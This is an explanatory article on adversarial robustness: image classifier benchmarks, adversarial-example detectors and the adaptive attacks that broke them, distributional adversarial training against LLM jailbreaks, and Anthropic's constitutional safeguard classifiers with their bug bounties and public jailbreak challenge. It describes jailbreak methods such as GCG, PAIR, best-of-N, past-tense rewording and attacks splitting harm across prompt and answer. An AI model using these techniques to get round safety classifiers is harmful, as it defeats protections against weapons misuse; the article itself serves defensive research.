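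The 90.46% is still a rough estimate. Three colleagues are a very small sample, and they also misread more than a tenth of the clean versions of these images. The attacks targeted the network, so the figure doesn't measure how people would do against attacks designed to fool them.

Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The second figure is somewhat too high, because the team looked for invalid images only among the model's mistakes. Any that the model happened to label "correctly" still count as correct answers.

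### The current figures

No result has clearly beaten the 73.71%, which RobustBench still ranked first on CIFAR-10 as of April 2026. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features, scored 75.28% when applied to the same model, but a stronger attack cut that to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives the uncorrected 75.28%. Huang and colleagues reached 72.03%, slightly below the record, with a sixth as many generated images.

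On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best result is older still. RobustBench ranked Wang and colleagues' 2023 model first at 42.67%. MeanSparse fell from 44.78% to 42.25% when it was attacked properly, which again put it below the model it modified. Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-100 model reached 37.43%, but they used only one million generated images.

The ImageNet experiments by Huang and colleagues are easier to interpret than the CIFAR-10 progression, because each network appears in all four settings with the same length of training. The budget is 4/255, and the generated set has 4 million images:

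| Training | ConvNeXt-B: clean | ConvNeXt-B: robust | ViT-B/16: clean | ViT-B/16: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 71.91% | 49.40% | 73.75% | 51.62% |
| Real images, alignment | 74.53% | 51.77% | 76.23% | 52.95% |
| Real and generated images | 74.40% | 54.34% | 74.67% | 54.88% |
| Real and generated images, alignment | 76.30% | 56.42% | 76.86% | 55.53% |

Generated images add 3 to 5 points of robust accuracy, and alignment adds up to 2 more. Both networks started from DINOv3, a model pretrained without labels on other images. ViT-B/16 trained from scratch with alignment reached 50.24%. These results are below the 59.56% that the top model on the public ImageNet leaderboard had reached by mid-2024.

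Generated data has also reduced, but not eliminated, the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary classifiers. The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 average 93.7% on clean images, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. On CIFAR-100 the figures are 74.9% and 96.1%, and on ImageNet they are 77.9% and 91.0%. Part of the gap exists because the ordinary classifiers have better architectures. All 30 robust ImageNet models together averaged 8.5 points lower than ordinary models of the same design.

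### The same idea for language models

After adversarial training, a chatbot can refuse harmful requests that contain elaborate attack strings but still answer the same requests when they are written in the past tense or in another language. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because the training prompts cover too little of what people might write, not because of the inner search for attacks.

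Their remedy, distributional adversarial training, uses a diffusion language model. This kind of model can fill in any missing part of a text, so a developer can fix a harmful response and have the model write prompts that would plausibly lead to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that worked best. They then trained on

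$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y,\;x \sim q(x \mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here $y$ is the harmful response, $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a refusal, and $q(x \mid y)$ is the diffusion model's distribution of prompts. The inner search changes the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens inside the model, to make the harmful response more likely than the refusal. The weight update then makes the refusal more likely than the harmful response. The KL term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to what they were.

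They also prove a bound. If the robust loss never exceeds $M$ in size, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by an average total variation distance of $\tau$ (0 when the two distributions are identical, 1 when they don't overlap), then

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\tau$$

where $R_{\text{pop}}$ is the average robust loss on real prompts and $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the average on generated ones. With $\tau = 0.1$, the two could differ by at most $0.2M$. The bound supports the general idea, but it gives no usable number. Nobody measured $\tau$, log-probabilities have no natural limit, and keeping only the 16 most effective prompts changes the distribution the theorem is about.

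The experiments are more informative. The table shows attack success rates on Llama3-8B, a Meta language model, over 100 harmful behaviours. GCG searches for an attack string using gradients, PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt, and best-of-N tries many random alterations. Inpainting is the diffusion method. In the last column, a behaviour counts as broken if any attack succeeded, including repeated tries of the original prompt.

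| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding attacks on the original prompts | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Generated prompts, no embedding attacks | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts and embedding attacks | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Training with only the generated prompts or only the inner search leaves 88% of the behaviours open to at least one attack, while using both lowers this to 36%. With only the generated prompts, the model resists natural-looking prompts but fails against random alterations, and with only the inner search the reverse is true.

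The test is partly circular, though, because inpainting produced both the training prompts and the strongest test attack. On the other attacks, adding generated prompts to the embedding attacks used in training made little difference for Llama3-8B, with PAIR succeeding less often and GCG slightly more often. The results on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from Alibaba, are more convincing because success rates fell for three attacks that had supplied no training data: from 14% to 0% for PAIR, from 11% to 2% for best-of-N and from 9% to 5% for GCG.

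Robustness depends heavily on which prompts the developer keeps. Hu and colleagues compared models matched for how often they answered harmless requests. They found that training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour gave 78% robustness against inpainting, while training on the 16 least effective gave 39%. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%.

The defence also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, which checks whether a model answers safe questions that sound dangerous, Llama3-8B's score fell from 0.66 to 0.46. Training with embedding attacks alone also gave 0.46, while training with generated prompts alone gave 0.54, so most of the lost helpfulness seems to come from the embedding attacks.

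## Training a detector to flag manipulated inputs

GanDef-Comb got much of its apparent robustness by flagging attacks instead of labelling them correctly. Other researchers aim only to flag attacks. Detecting that an input was changed looks easier than working out what it was before, and a bank that holds a suspicious payment for review may not need to classify it. Researchers usually train such a detector on clean inputs and on attacks against the classifier it protects.

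### Three designs

The simplest design is a binary detector that runs alongside the classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe one by Gong and colleagues. The developer trains the main classifier as usual, makes an attacked copy of every training image, and trains a second network to tell the originals from the copies. Chatbot developers do something similar when they screen prompts with a separate classifier.

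*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) adds an output to a classifier with $K$ ordinary classes, so that attacked inputs become class $K+1$. The developer trains a first model on clean data, attacks it, labels every attacked image $K+1$, and trains a new model on the clean and attacked images together. On average, the extra class lowered accuracy on clean data by 0.2 points.

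In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen, Genewein and colleagues added a small detector network that branches off partway through the classifier and takes the features computed there as input instead of the pixels. They trained the classifier first, froze its weights, and then trained the detector on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and an attacked copy of each. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) puts a detector on every hidden layer and combines the results, because attacks leave different traces at different depths.

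A separate detector needs a threshold score above which it flags an input. The developer can run the detector on clean inputs it wasn't trained on and choose the score that only 1% of them exceed, which sets the false positive rate at about 1%. At that rate, a bank with 100,000 genuine payments a day would get about 1,000 false alarms a day. The extra-class model needs no threshold, because it flags an input whenever class $K+1$ gets the highest output. A developer could add a constant to that output to make flags rarer or more common.

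A detector's threshold should be set using real clean inputs. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) trained a detector on simulated physics events and on attacked copies of them, then ran it on real events. At decision thresholds above 0.8, the detector accepted only about 80% of clean events. The paper warns against assuming that real clean events all behave like simulated ones.

The system can refuse a flagged input. Metzen and colleagues suggest that a partly autonomous machine could turn off its autonomous mode and ask a person to take over. With a separate detector, that person can still see the classifier's label, whereas a model with an extra class for attacks outputs only "attack" unless the developer also looks at the next-highest output.

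All three designs depend on the attacks in the training data. Metzen and colleagues found that their detectors also caught similar and weaker attacks, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that another binary detector missed attacks whose perturbation budget differed from the one used in training, especially if it was smaller. Serban and colleagues add that the best layer for an inner detector varies with the attack, so a developer may have to train several.

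### Why the attacker still has room

Without a detector, the attacker needs an allowed input that the classifier gets wrong. A detector with score $D$ and threshold $\tau$ adds a third condition:

$$x' \in S(x), \qquad C(x') \neq y, \qquad D(x') \le \tau$$

The attacker fails only if no input meets all three conditions. With a budget of 0.3, the thief facing the linear fraud scorer could move a payment from (0.9, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.8), where it scored −0.1 and went through. Suppose the bank trains a detector on such attacks, and the detector learns to flag any payment with $x_2$ above 0.75. It catches (0.6, 0.8), but the thief can instead submit (0.6, 0.72), which scores −0.02 and is not flagged.

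The thief now has to keep $x_2$ between 0.7 and 0.75, whereas before, any value from 0.7 to 0.8 could work. Flagging every payment with $x_2$ of 0.7 or more would stop the thief, but it would also flag the genuine payment at (0.5, 0.7).

Metzen and colleagues anticipated attackers who know about the detector. They built an attack that tries to raise a weighted sum of two losses,

$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{\text{cls}}(x', y) + \sigma\,J_{\text{det}}(x', 1)$$

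where $J_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss and $J_{\text{det}}(x', 1)$ is the detector's loss when the right answer is "attack". The weight $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the effort goes into fooling the detector. They then trained the detector on fresh attacks of this kind, with $\sigma$ chosen at random, much as PGD training does for a classifier. They reported that this made the detector harder to fool.

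### Ten detectors under stronger attacks

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including all three designs. They first attacked only the classifier, as an attacker unaware of the detector would, but with a stronger method than many of the original tests had used. Then they attacked the classifier and detector together. In each attack, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that worked, with no fixed budget, so a good detector should force much larger changes.

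| Detector | Images | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who targets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | Handwritten digits | Detects 98.5% | Succeeds every time, with changes 10% larger |
| Binary, on pixels | Handwritten digits | 98% accuracy | Succeeds every time, with changes 13% larger |
| Binary, on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | Detects 81%, with 28% false positives | Succeeds, with changes 34% larger |

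The inner-layer detector had caught 99% of attacks from simpler algorithms. The 34% increase is also less useful than it sounds, because the changes were still too small to see. On CIFAR-10, the extra-class and pixel detectors did badly even against an attacker who didn't know about them. When they caught 70% of attacks, they also wrongly flagged 40% of clean inputs.

Carlini and Wagner trained the inner-layer detector on fixed attacks, as they had the pixel detector, so their result doesn't cover the hardened version that Metzen and colleagues had proposed.

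Keeping the detector's weights secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner trained two extra-class models, each on a different half of the training data. When they attacked the first model, 98% of the attacks also fooled the second. The changes to the inputs were only 4% larger than in the same experiment without a defence.

The other seven detectors relied on statistical tests or on simple changes to the input or the classifier. One used principal component analysis and worked on handwritten digits, but only because the attacks had altered border pixels that are zero in nearly every real digit. On CIFAR-10, it found no such difference between real and manipulated images. The most successful detector added randomness to the classifier and flagged images for which the classifier's answers varied. To evade it on CIFAR-10, attackers had to make changes about five times larger, but people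 still couldn't see them.

Carlini and Wagner also advise researchers to report the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, because a detector can have high accuracy and still raise many false alarms. The average accuracies reported for observer networks, 92.74% on one dataset and 90.53% on another, don't show the false positive rate, and they come from tests with only four existing attacks.

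### One detector per class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, set out to build a detector that withstands attackers who know about it. They train $K$ detectors, one for each class. Detector $k$ learns to separate real images of class $k$ from images of other classes that an attacker has altered to pass as class $k$:

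$$\min_{\theta_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x:\,y \neq k}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(h_k(x'), 0\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x:\,y = k}\Big[L\big(h_k(x), 1\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_k(x)$ is the detector's probability that $x$ is a real image of class $k$, and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. If the detector gives 0.9 to a real image of its class and 0.4 to an attacked image from another class, the losses are about 0.11 and 0.51. PGD carries out the inner maximisation, so each detector trains against the worst attacks PGD can find against it. The training is asymmetrical because PGD attacks only images from other classes.

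In use, detector $k$ only has to catch altered images that the classifier also labels $k$. Yin and colleagues dropped that condition from the inner search. This can only raise the maximum, so the detectors train against a harder set of attacks than they need to.

Yin and colleagues used the detectors in two ways. In the integrated system, an ordinary classifier picks a class, and the system flags the image if that class's detector scores it below a threshold. The generative system has no ordinary classifier, so it picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and flags the image if that score is below the threshold. They tested with one threshold for all classes but recommend choosing a separate one for each detector in practice.

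Their main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a detector scores a random real image of its class above a random attacked image from another class. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3, all ten detectors had AUCs above 0.99. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, the AUCs ranged from 0.79 to 0.96, averaging 0.89. Lengthening the attack from 40 to 500 PGD steps lowered the first detector's AUC only slightly, from 0.923 to 0.920.

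The step size used in training mattered a lot. With a budget of 2/255, a detector trained on steps of 1/255 had an AUC of 0.997 against an attack with ten steps of 0.5/255, but only 0.885 against one with 40 steps of 0.1/255. A detector trained on steps of 0.5/255 scored about 0.99 against both.

Yin and colleagues measured how much an attacker must change an image to fool the system when it wrongly flags 5% of clean images. The average ℓ2 change was 5.65 on digits and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.68 and 1.1 for the randomised detector that did best in Carlini and Wagner's tests. They caution that these distances are imprecise, and they chose their CIFAR-10 checkpoints by test performance. The generative system takes about ten times as long as an ordinary classifier to process an image.

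They say the method gives a performance guarantee against norm-bounded attackers. But their evidence comes from running attacks, and a better attack could show that the guarantee doesn't hold.

### The later test of this detector

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found a successful attack on Yin and colleagues' method. They call the defence "Asymmetrical Adversarial Training" but cite Yin and colleagues' paper under its full title. They write that Yin and colleagues seemed to have done everything right, and that they initially expected the defence to hold.

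Yin and colleagues tested the integrated system with a weak attack. The system uses only the detector for the class that the classifier predicts, but the attack raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes, which could belong to a detector that the system would not use for that input. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and kept the best result.

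At a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, this lowered the integrated system's robust accuracy from 30% to 11% and the generative system's from 55% to 37%. These figures count a flagged attack as a success for the defence. Even so, 37% is lower than the roughly 46% that Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network achieved without flagging any inputs.

More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, so Tramèr and colleagues think their figures are close to the true robustness. They suspect that the training is part of the problem, because it teaches the detectors for the wrong classes to reject an attacked image but never teaches the right class's detector to accept it. Training every detector on every attacked image might work better.

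### What a good detector would imply

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Researchers can use this result to spot implausible claims about a detector before anyone has found an attack that defeats it.

In the proof, a detector is a system that either labels an input or flags it. It is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or flags it. Flagging the clean input $x$ counts as an error, so a detector that flags everything is not robust.

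The classifier has no option to flag. When it receives a possibly attacked input $\hat{x}$, it does the following:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector gives a label, return it.
2. If the detector flags $\hat{x}$, search within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any input that the detector doesn't flag, and return that input's label.

Suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search in step 2 must then succeed, because the original $x$ is within range and the detector doesn't flag it. The search may find some other input $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

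$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$, so it either flags $x'$ or labels it correctly. The search has ruled out flagged inputs, so the label is correct.

Suppose a bank's system labels scaled amounts below 0.35 as genuine and above 0.65 as fraud, and flags everything in between. A fraud at 0.8 is safe at $\epsilon = 0.4$, because the thief can lower the amount only to 0.4, which the system flags. If the thief lowers it to 0.6, the classifier searches from 0.4 to 0.8, where the only unflagged amounts are above 0.65, and correctly answers "fraud". If the thief lowers it to 0.5, the search runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and could find either label. The theorem doesn't cover this change of 0.3, because it is more than $\epsilon/2$.

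The construction is not a practical classifier because the search it requires is easy for a single number but infeasible for an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so trying only two values for each would take $2^{3072}$ attempts. A gradient search would be much faster but could miss the unflagged inputs.

Tramèr's classifier is still informative, because it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, not of computation, seems to limit robust classifiers, so even a very slow classifier with record robustness would be surprising. Diffusion-generated images later weakened this argument somewhat, because developers used extra computation to improve robustness without collecting new photographs. But they used that computation for training, whereas Tramèr's classifier uses it for a search at test time, and nobody has shown that test-time computation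 helps as much.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Four of the CIFAR-10 claims, by Yin, Miller, Raghuram, Roth and their respective colleagues, show the comparison:

| Detector | Budget $\epsilon$ | Claimed robust accuracy with flagging, at $\epsilon$ | Best known classifier, at $\epsilon/2$ |
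|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 1.7 (ℓ2) | at least 90% | 66% |
| Miller and colleagues | 2.9 (ℓ2) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | 4.0 (ℓ2) | at least 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 66% | 79% |

Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the papers tested against fixed attacks and assumed the results would hold for all attacks. A claim that fails the check could still be true, but anyone making it should then also claim a breakthrough in classification and expect the scrutiny that such a breakthrough would get. Passing the check proves little, since the detector by Roth and colleagues passes even though Tramèr and colleagues had already broken it in 2020.

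The comparison has to use current results for classifiers. The record on CIFAR-10 is now about 74% robust accuracy at 8/255, so a reported 90% for a detector at 16/255 would be suspect.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$. Allowing a defence to flag inputs therefore roughly doubles the perturbation size it can withstand. Results for defences with proven robustness fit this well. On CIFAR-10, a leading classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a leading detector had 37% at 8/255.

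The theorem requires a true distance, which must be the same in both directions and satisfy the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels changed, doesn't qualify. MalGAN's threat model doesn't fit directly either, because the attacker can add features but not remove them.

### When a detector is worth adding

A developer can add a binary or inner-layer detector to a working system without retraining the classifier. This is useful when retraining would be expensive or when another company supplies the model. The detector doesn't change the classifier's labels, so its drawbacks are false alarms and some extra computation.

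Detectors can also stop people who reuse published attacks without adapting them. On handwritten digits, the extra-class and pixel detectors caught nearly all attacks from two simple algorithms, including the fast gradient sign method. Metzen and colleagues add that users often see a classifier's answer but not the detector's, so an attacker has less information. Carlini and Wagner's experiment with separately trained copies suggests that a skilled attacker can evade a detector without seeing its output.

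In card fraud, even a detector that misses some attacks can make them more expensive. Suppose a detector flags 60% of rewritten payments, the scorer would have accepted all of them, and the thief loses a stolen card with each flag. The thief then needs 2.5 cards on average for each successful payment, instead of one. A thief who learns from each failure would need fewer.

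## Safeguard classifiers trained on attacks written by language models

When the inputs are text, a language model can write the attacks instead of a GAN. A developer can request attacks even on subjects where few real ones exist.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguard classifiers that researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained on attacks written by language models. The researchers wanted to block jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a chatbot's safety training. They were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field, because a non-expert trying to make a chemical or biological weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

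### From written rules to training data

The training data come from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The steps are:

1. Write down which content is forbidden and which is permitted. The chemical-weapons constitution forbids help with producing certain restricted chemicals and permits school chemistry. It also counts unrelated crimes as permitted, because this classifier's only job is to catch chemical weapons.
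2. Ask a "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse, to write questions across all the categories, and then harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Use another prompted model to remove refusals. A refusal filed under "harmful" would teach the classifier to block refusals.
4. Translate and paraphrase the examples, vary the instructions around them, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, alone and in combination.
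5. Add attacks from automated red teaming, in which a language model attacks a system to find its weaknesses.
6. Add a pool of harmless questions and answers, to keep false positives down.

Sharma and colleagues report that data generated from the rules describing permitted content improved robustness by over 40%. They think a classifier that recognises harmless questions can use a stricter threshold without blocking too many of them.

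Most of this work is closer to the diffusion method for images than to MalGAN, because the language model writes examples from a description and isn't trained to beat the classifier. Only the red-teaming step searches for inputs that defeat a particular system.

### When generated attacks make the classifier worse

In automated red teaming, a model receives descriptions of known jailbreaks and a forbidden question. It outlines a conversation, fills in each stage, and tries the result on the target. Other models then check whether the target's answer is harmful and isn't a refusal. Successful attacks go into a pool of examples for later attempts.

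Those checks let through many attacks that had drawn out something harmful but hadn't answered the original question, and training on them lowered the classifier's performance. Training on everything that passed also made it refuse too many harmless prompts. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared each answer with the one a helpful-only model gave to the original question, and kept the attack only if the two overlapped enough. They balanced the attacks they kept with about as many harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and harmless questions together made up less than 2% of the training examples.

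For a later version, Sharma and colleagues dropped all the red-teaming data because its "benign" examples were too similar to the forbidden categories. They caution that they didn't test all their practical advice in controlled experiments.

With generated photographs, even bad images gave better results than none. Generated attacks probably differ because their labels are less reliable. A blurry picture of a truck usually still shows a truck, but an attack that elicits nothing useful is a doubtful example of "harmful".

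In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used an automated search to improve the prompt that wrote their test attacks. Their scoring originally counted a missing response as a successful attack, and the search sometimes found attacks that crashed the server. They had to change the scoring so that a missing response counted as a failed attack.

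### Two classifiers and a loss for every token

The finished safeguard has an input classifier, which reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which reads the answer as the chatbot writes it. Both are fine-tuned language models. The input classifier completes a sentence saying whether the conversation is harmful. The output classifier has an added layer that gives a score at every token, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold.

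The training label $y$ covers the whole answer, but the classifier has to decide from the part written so far. For an answer with tokens $t_1$ to $t_T$, the loss is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}(y, p_k)$$

$L_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, which acts as a regulariser with weight $\lambda$. BCE is binary cross-entropy, and $p_k$ is the predicted probability, after $k$ tokens, that the whole answer is harmful. It mixes the current score $s_k$ with the highest score so far:

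$$p_k = (1-\omega)\,s_k + \omega \max_{j \le k} s_j$$

If a harmless answer of three tokens gets scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, the losses add up to about 2.07 with $\omega = 0$. With $\omega = 1$, the third prediction stays at 0.8 and the total rises to 3.32. The heavier penalty suits a system that can't take back a decision to stop. But the gradient then flows only through the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable, so Sharma and colleagues start with $\omega = 0$ and raise it to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

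### The prototype and the bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They count 183 participants as active, meaning those who sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. From usage logs and participants' own reports, the researchers estimate that the attacks took about 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

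To count as universal, a jailbreak had to produce answers to all ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer. None of the 113 reports met this standard, though nine contained such answers to more than six questions. Under a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the helpful-only model's answers, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports.

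One report seemed at first to succeed because a deployment error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably treat this as a fault outside the classifier, though a real attacker could still have exploited it.

Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed that the challenge asked for one universal jailbreak, because an attack that works on only some of the questions would also expose worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues answer with a simple model of a long project. They assume that an attacker using an unguarded chatbot has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the safeguard, the attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, which lowers the average chance to 77%. The attacker is then about eight times less likely to finish ten steps, and more than 30,000 times less likely to finish fifty.

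The large number depends on treating every step as independent. They acknowledge that people can often recover from a bad answer by asking again. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for short projects and for attackers who already know most of the steps.

### The later version and its automated test

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for it to be deployed. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the rules for what was permitted, used more training data and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They tested it on generated jailbreak attempts, including 5,681 that used methods not used to augment the training data.

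Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a chatbot guarded by classifiers refused over 95% of held-out attacks, compared with 14% for the same chatbot without them. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which wasn't a statistically significant increase. They added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

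False positives were more common on chemistry questions. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry-related user questions, and 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The 95% figure may be slightly too high, because Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset while keeping false positives within set limits.

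| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Red-teaming data in training | Yes | No |
| Attackers | People who could adapt | A fixed set of prompts |
| Measure | Universal jailbreaks found | Share of attempts refused |
| Result | None in over 3,000 estimated hours | Over 95% |
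| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% in total | 0.38 points more |

The thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak and the 0.38% increase in refusals were results for different versions of the system. The bug bounty tested an earlier classifier that blocked nearly half of all traffic, while the 0.38% figure is for a later version. Blocking that much traffic leaves an attacker far fewer prompts that could work, so the bug bounty can't show how long the later version would have lasted.

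The 95% figure can't replace the bug bounty either. The other 5% of attempts could come from many methods that rarely work or from one that works nearly every time, and only the second would be a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues checked that no single transformation in their test got answers to all ten questions, but people who can see what the system blocks may still find a method that wasn't tested.

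They also retrained the prototype's classifiers with the improved method and replayed a sample of the bug-bounty prompts. Attacks succeeded less often than against the prototype, and only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic was refused. This is encouraging, but the participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype and had no chance to adapt them to the retrained classifiers.

### The public test

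In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, within the range estimated for the bug bounty. No one got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline.

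Anthropic points out that the test made attacks easier because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could investigate users who kept triggering them and patch any weakness. Both points are fair, but participants still found a universal jailbreak within the week, which nobody had done in two months of the earlier programme. Quick patching also depends on someone noticing the successful attack.

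### Reading the question and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next system. Further testing had found attacks in which the prompt and the answer each looked harmless when classified separately. Some of these attacks also made the chatbot much less capable. On GPQA questions, one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues worried about the difference between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce capability less.

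Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It takes 50% more computation than the separate classifiers because a larger model has to read every answer. To offset this, they use a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little computation checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. A false positive at the first stage then adds some computation but doesn't block the user.

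The final system replaces the first stage with a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the chatbot's own internal activations. The chatbot computes these anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. At each token it computes a weighted sum of the activations, and in training Cunningham and colleagues average this score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set it off. They then weight each token's loss by

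$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\bar z_k/\tau)}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$, here 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

The weighting addresses a weakness in the token-by-token loss. A harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same harmless sentence, and the token-by-token loss would push the predicted probability of harm for that sentence towards 50%. Suppose a harmful exchange has one opening token that scores −4 and one dangerous token that scores 2. The opening token gets only about 0.25% of the weight, so scoring it as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless exchange, any high score gets most of the weight, which strongly discourages false alarms.

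In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. The pair did better on stored attacks than either did alone, apparently because they make different mistakes.

### What the successor costs and how well it held up

For each version, people again tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

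| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

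The final system greatly reduces the computation needed. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* estimates that using it to guard Claude Opus 4.0 would add roughly 1% to the model's computation.

The evidence for better robustness is weaker because the counts are small. If the final system were as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but people build on their earlier attempts. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed during the programme.

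No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours, but the history of the two-stage cascade is a reason for caution. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* claims that the cascade protects against universal jailbreaks, based on more than 560,000 queries. In a footnote to the January 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

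The improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% of the separate classifiers in the same comparison, and slightly higher than the rates of the two versions before it. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but that figure was an increase in refusals, measured on 5,000 conversations with a different set of classifiers.

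### Probes on inputs unlike their training data

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini, Google's family of models, to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. Unlike Anthropic's final system, these probes read only the input. The work has informed probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

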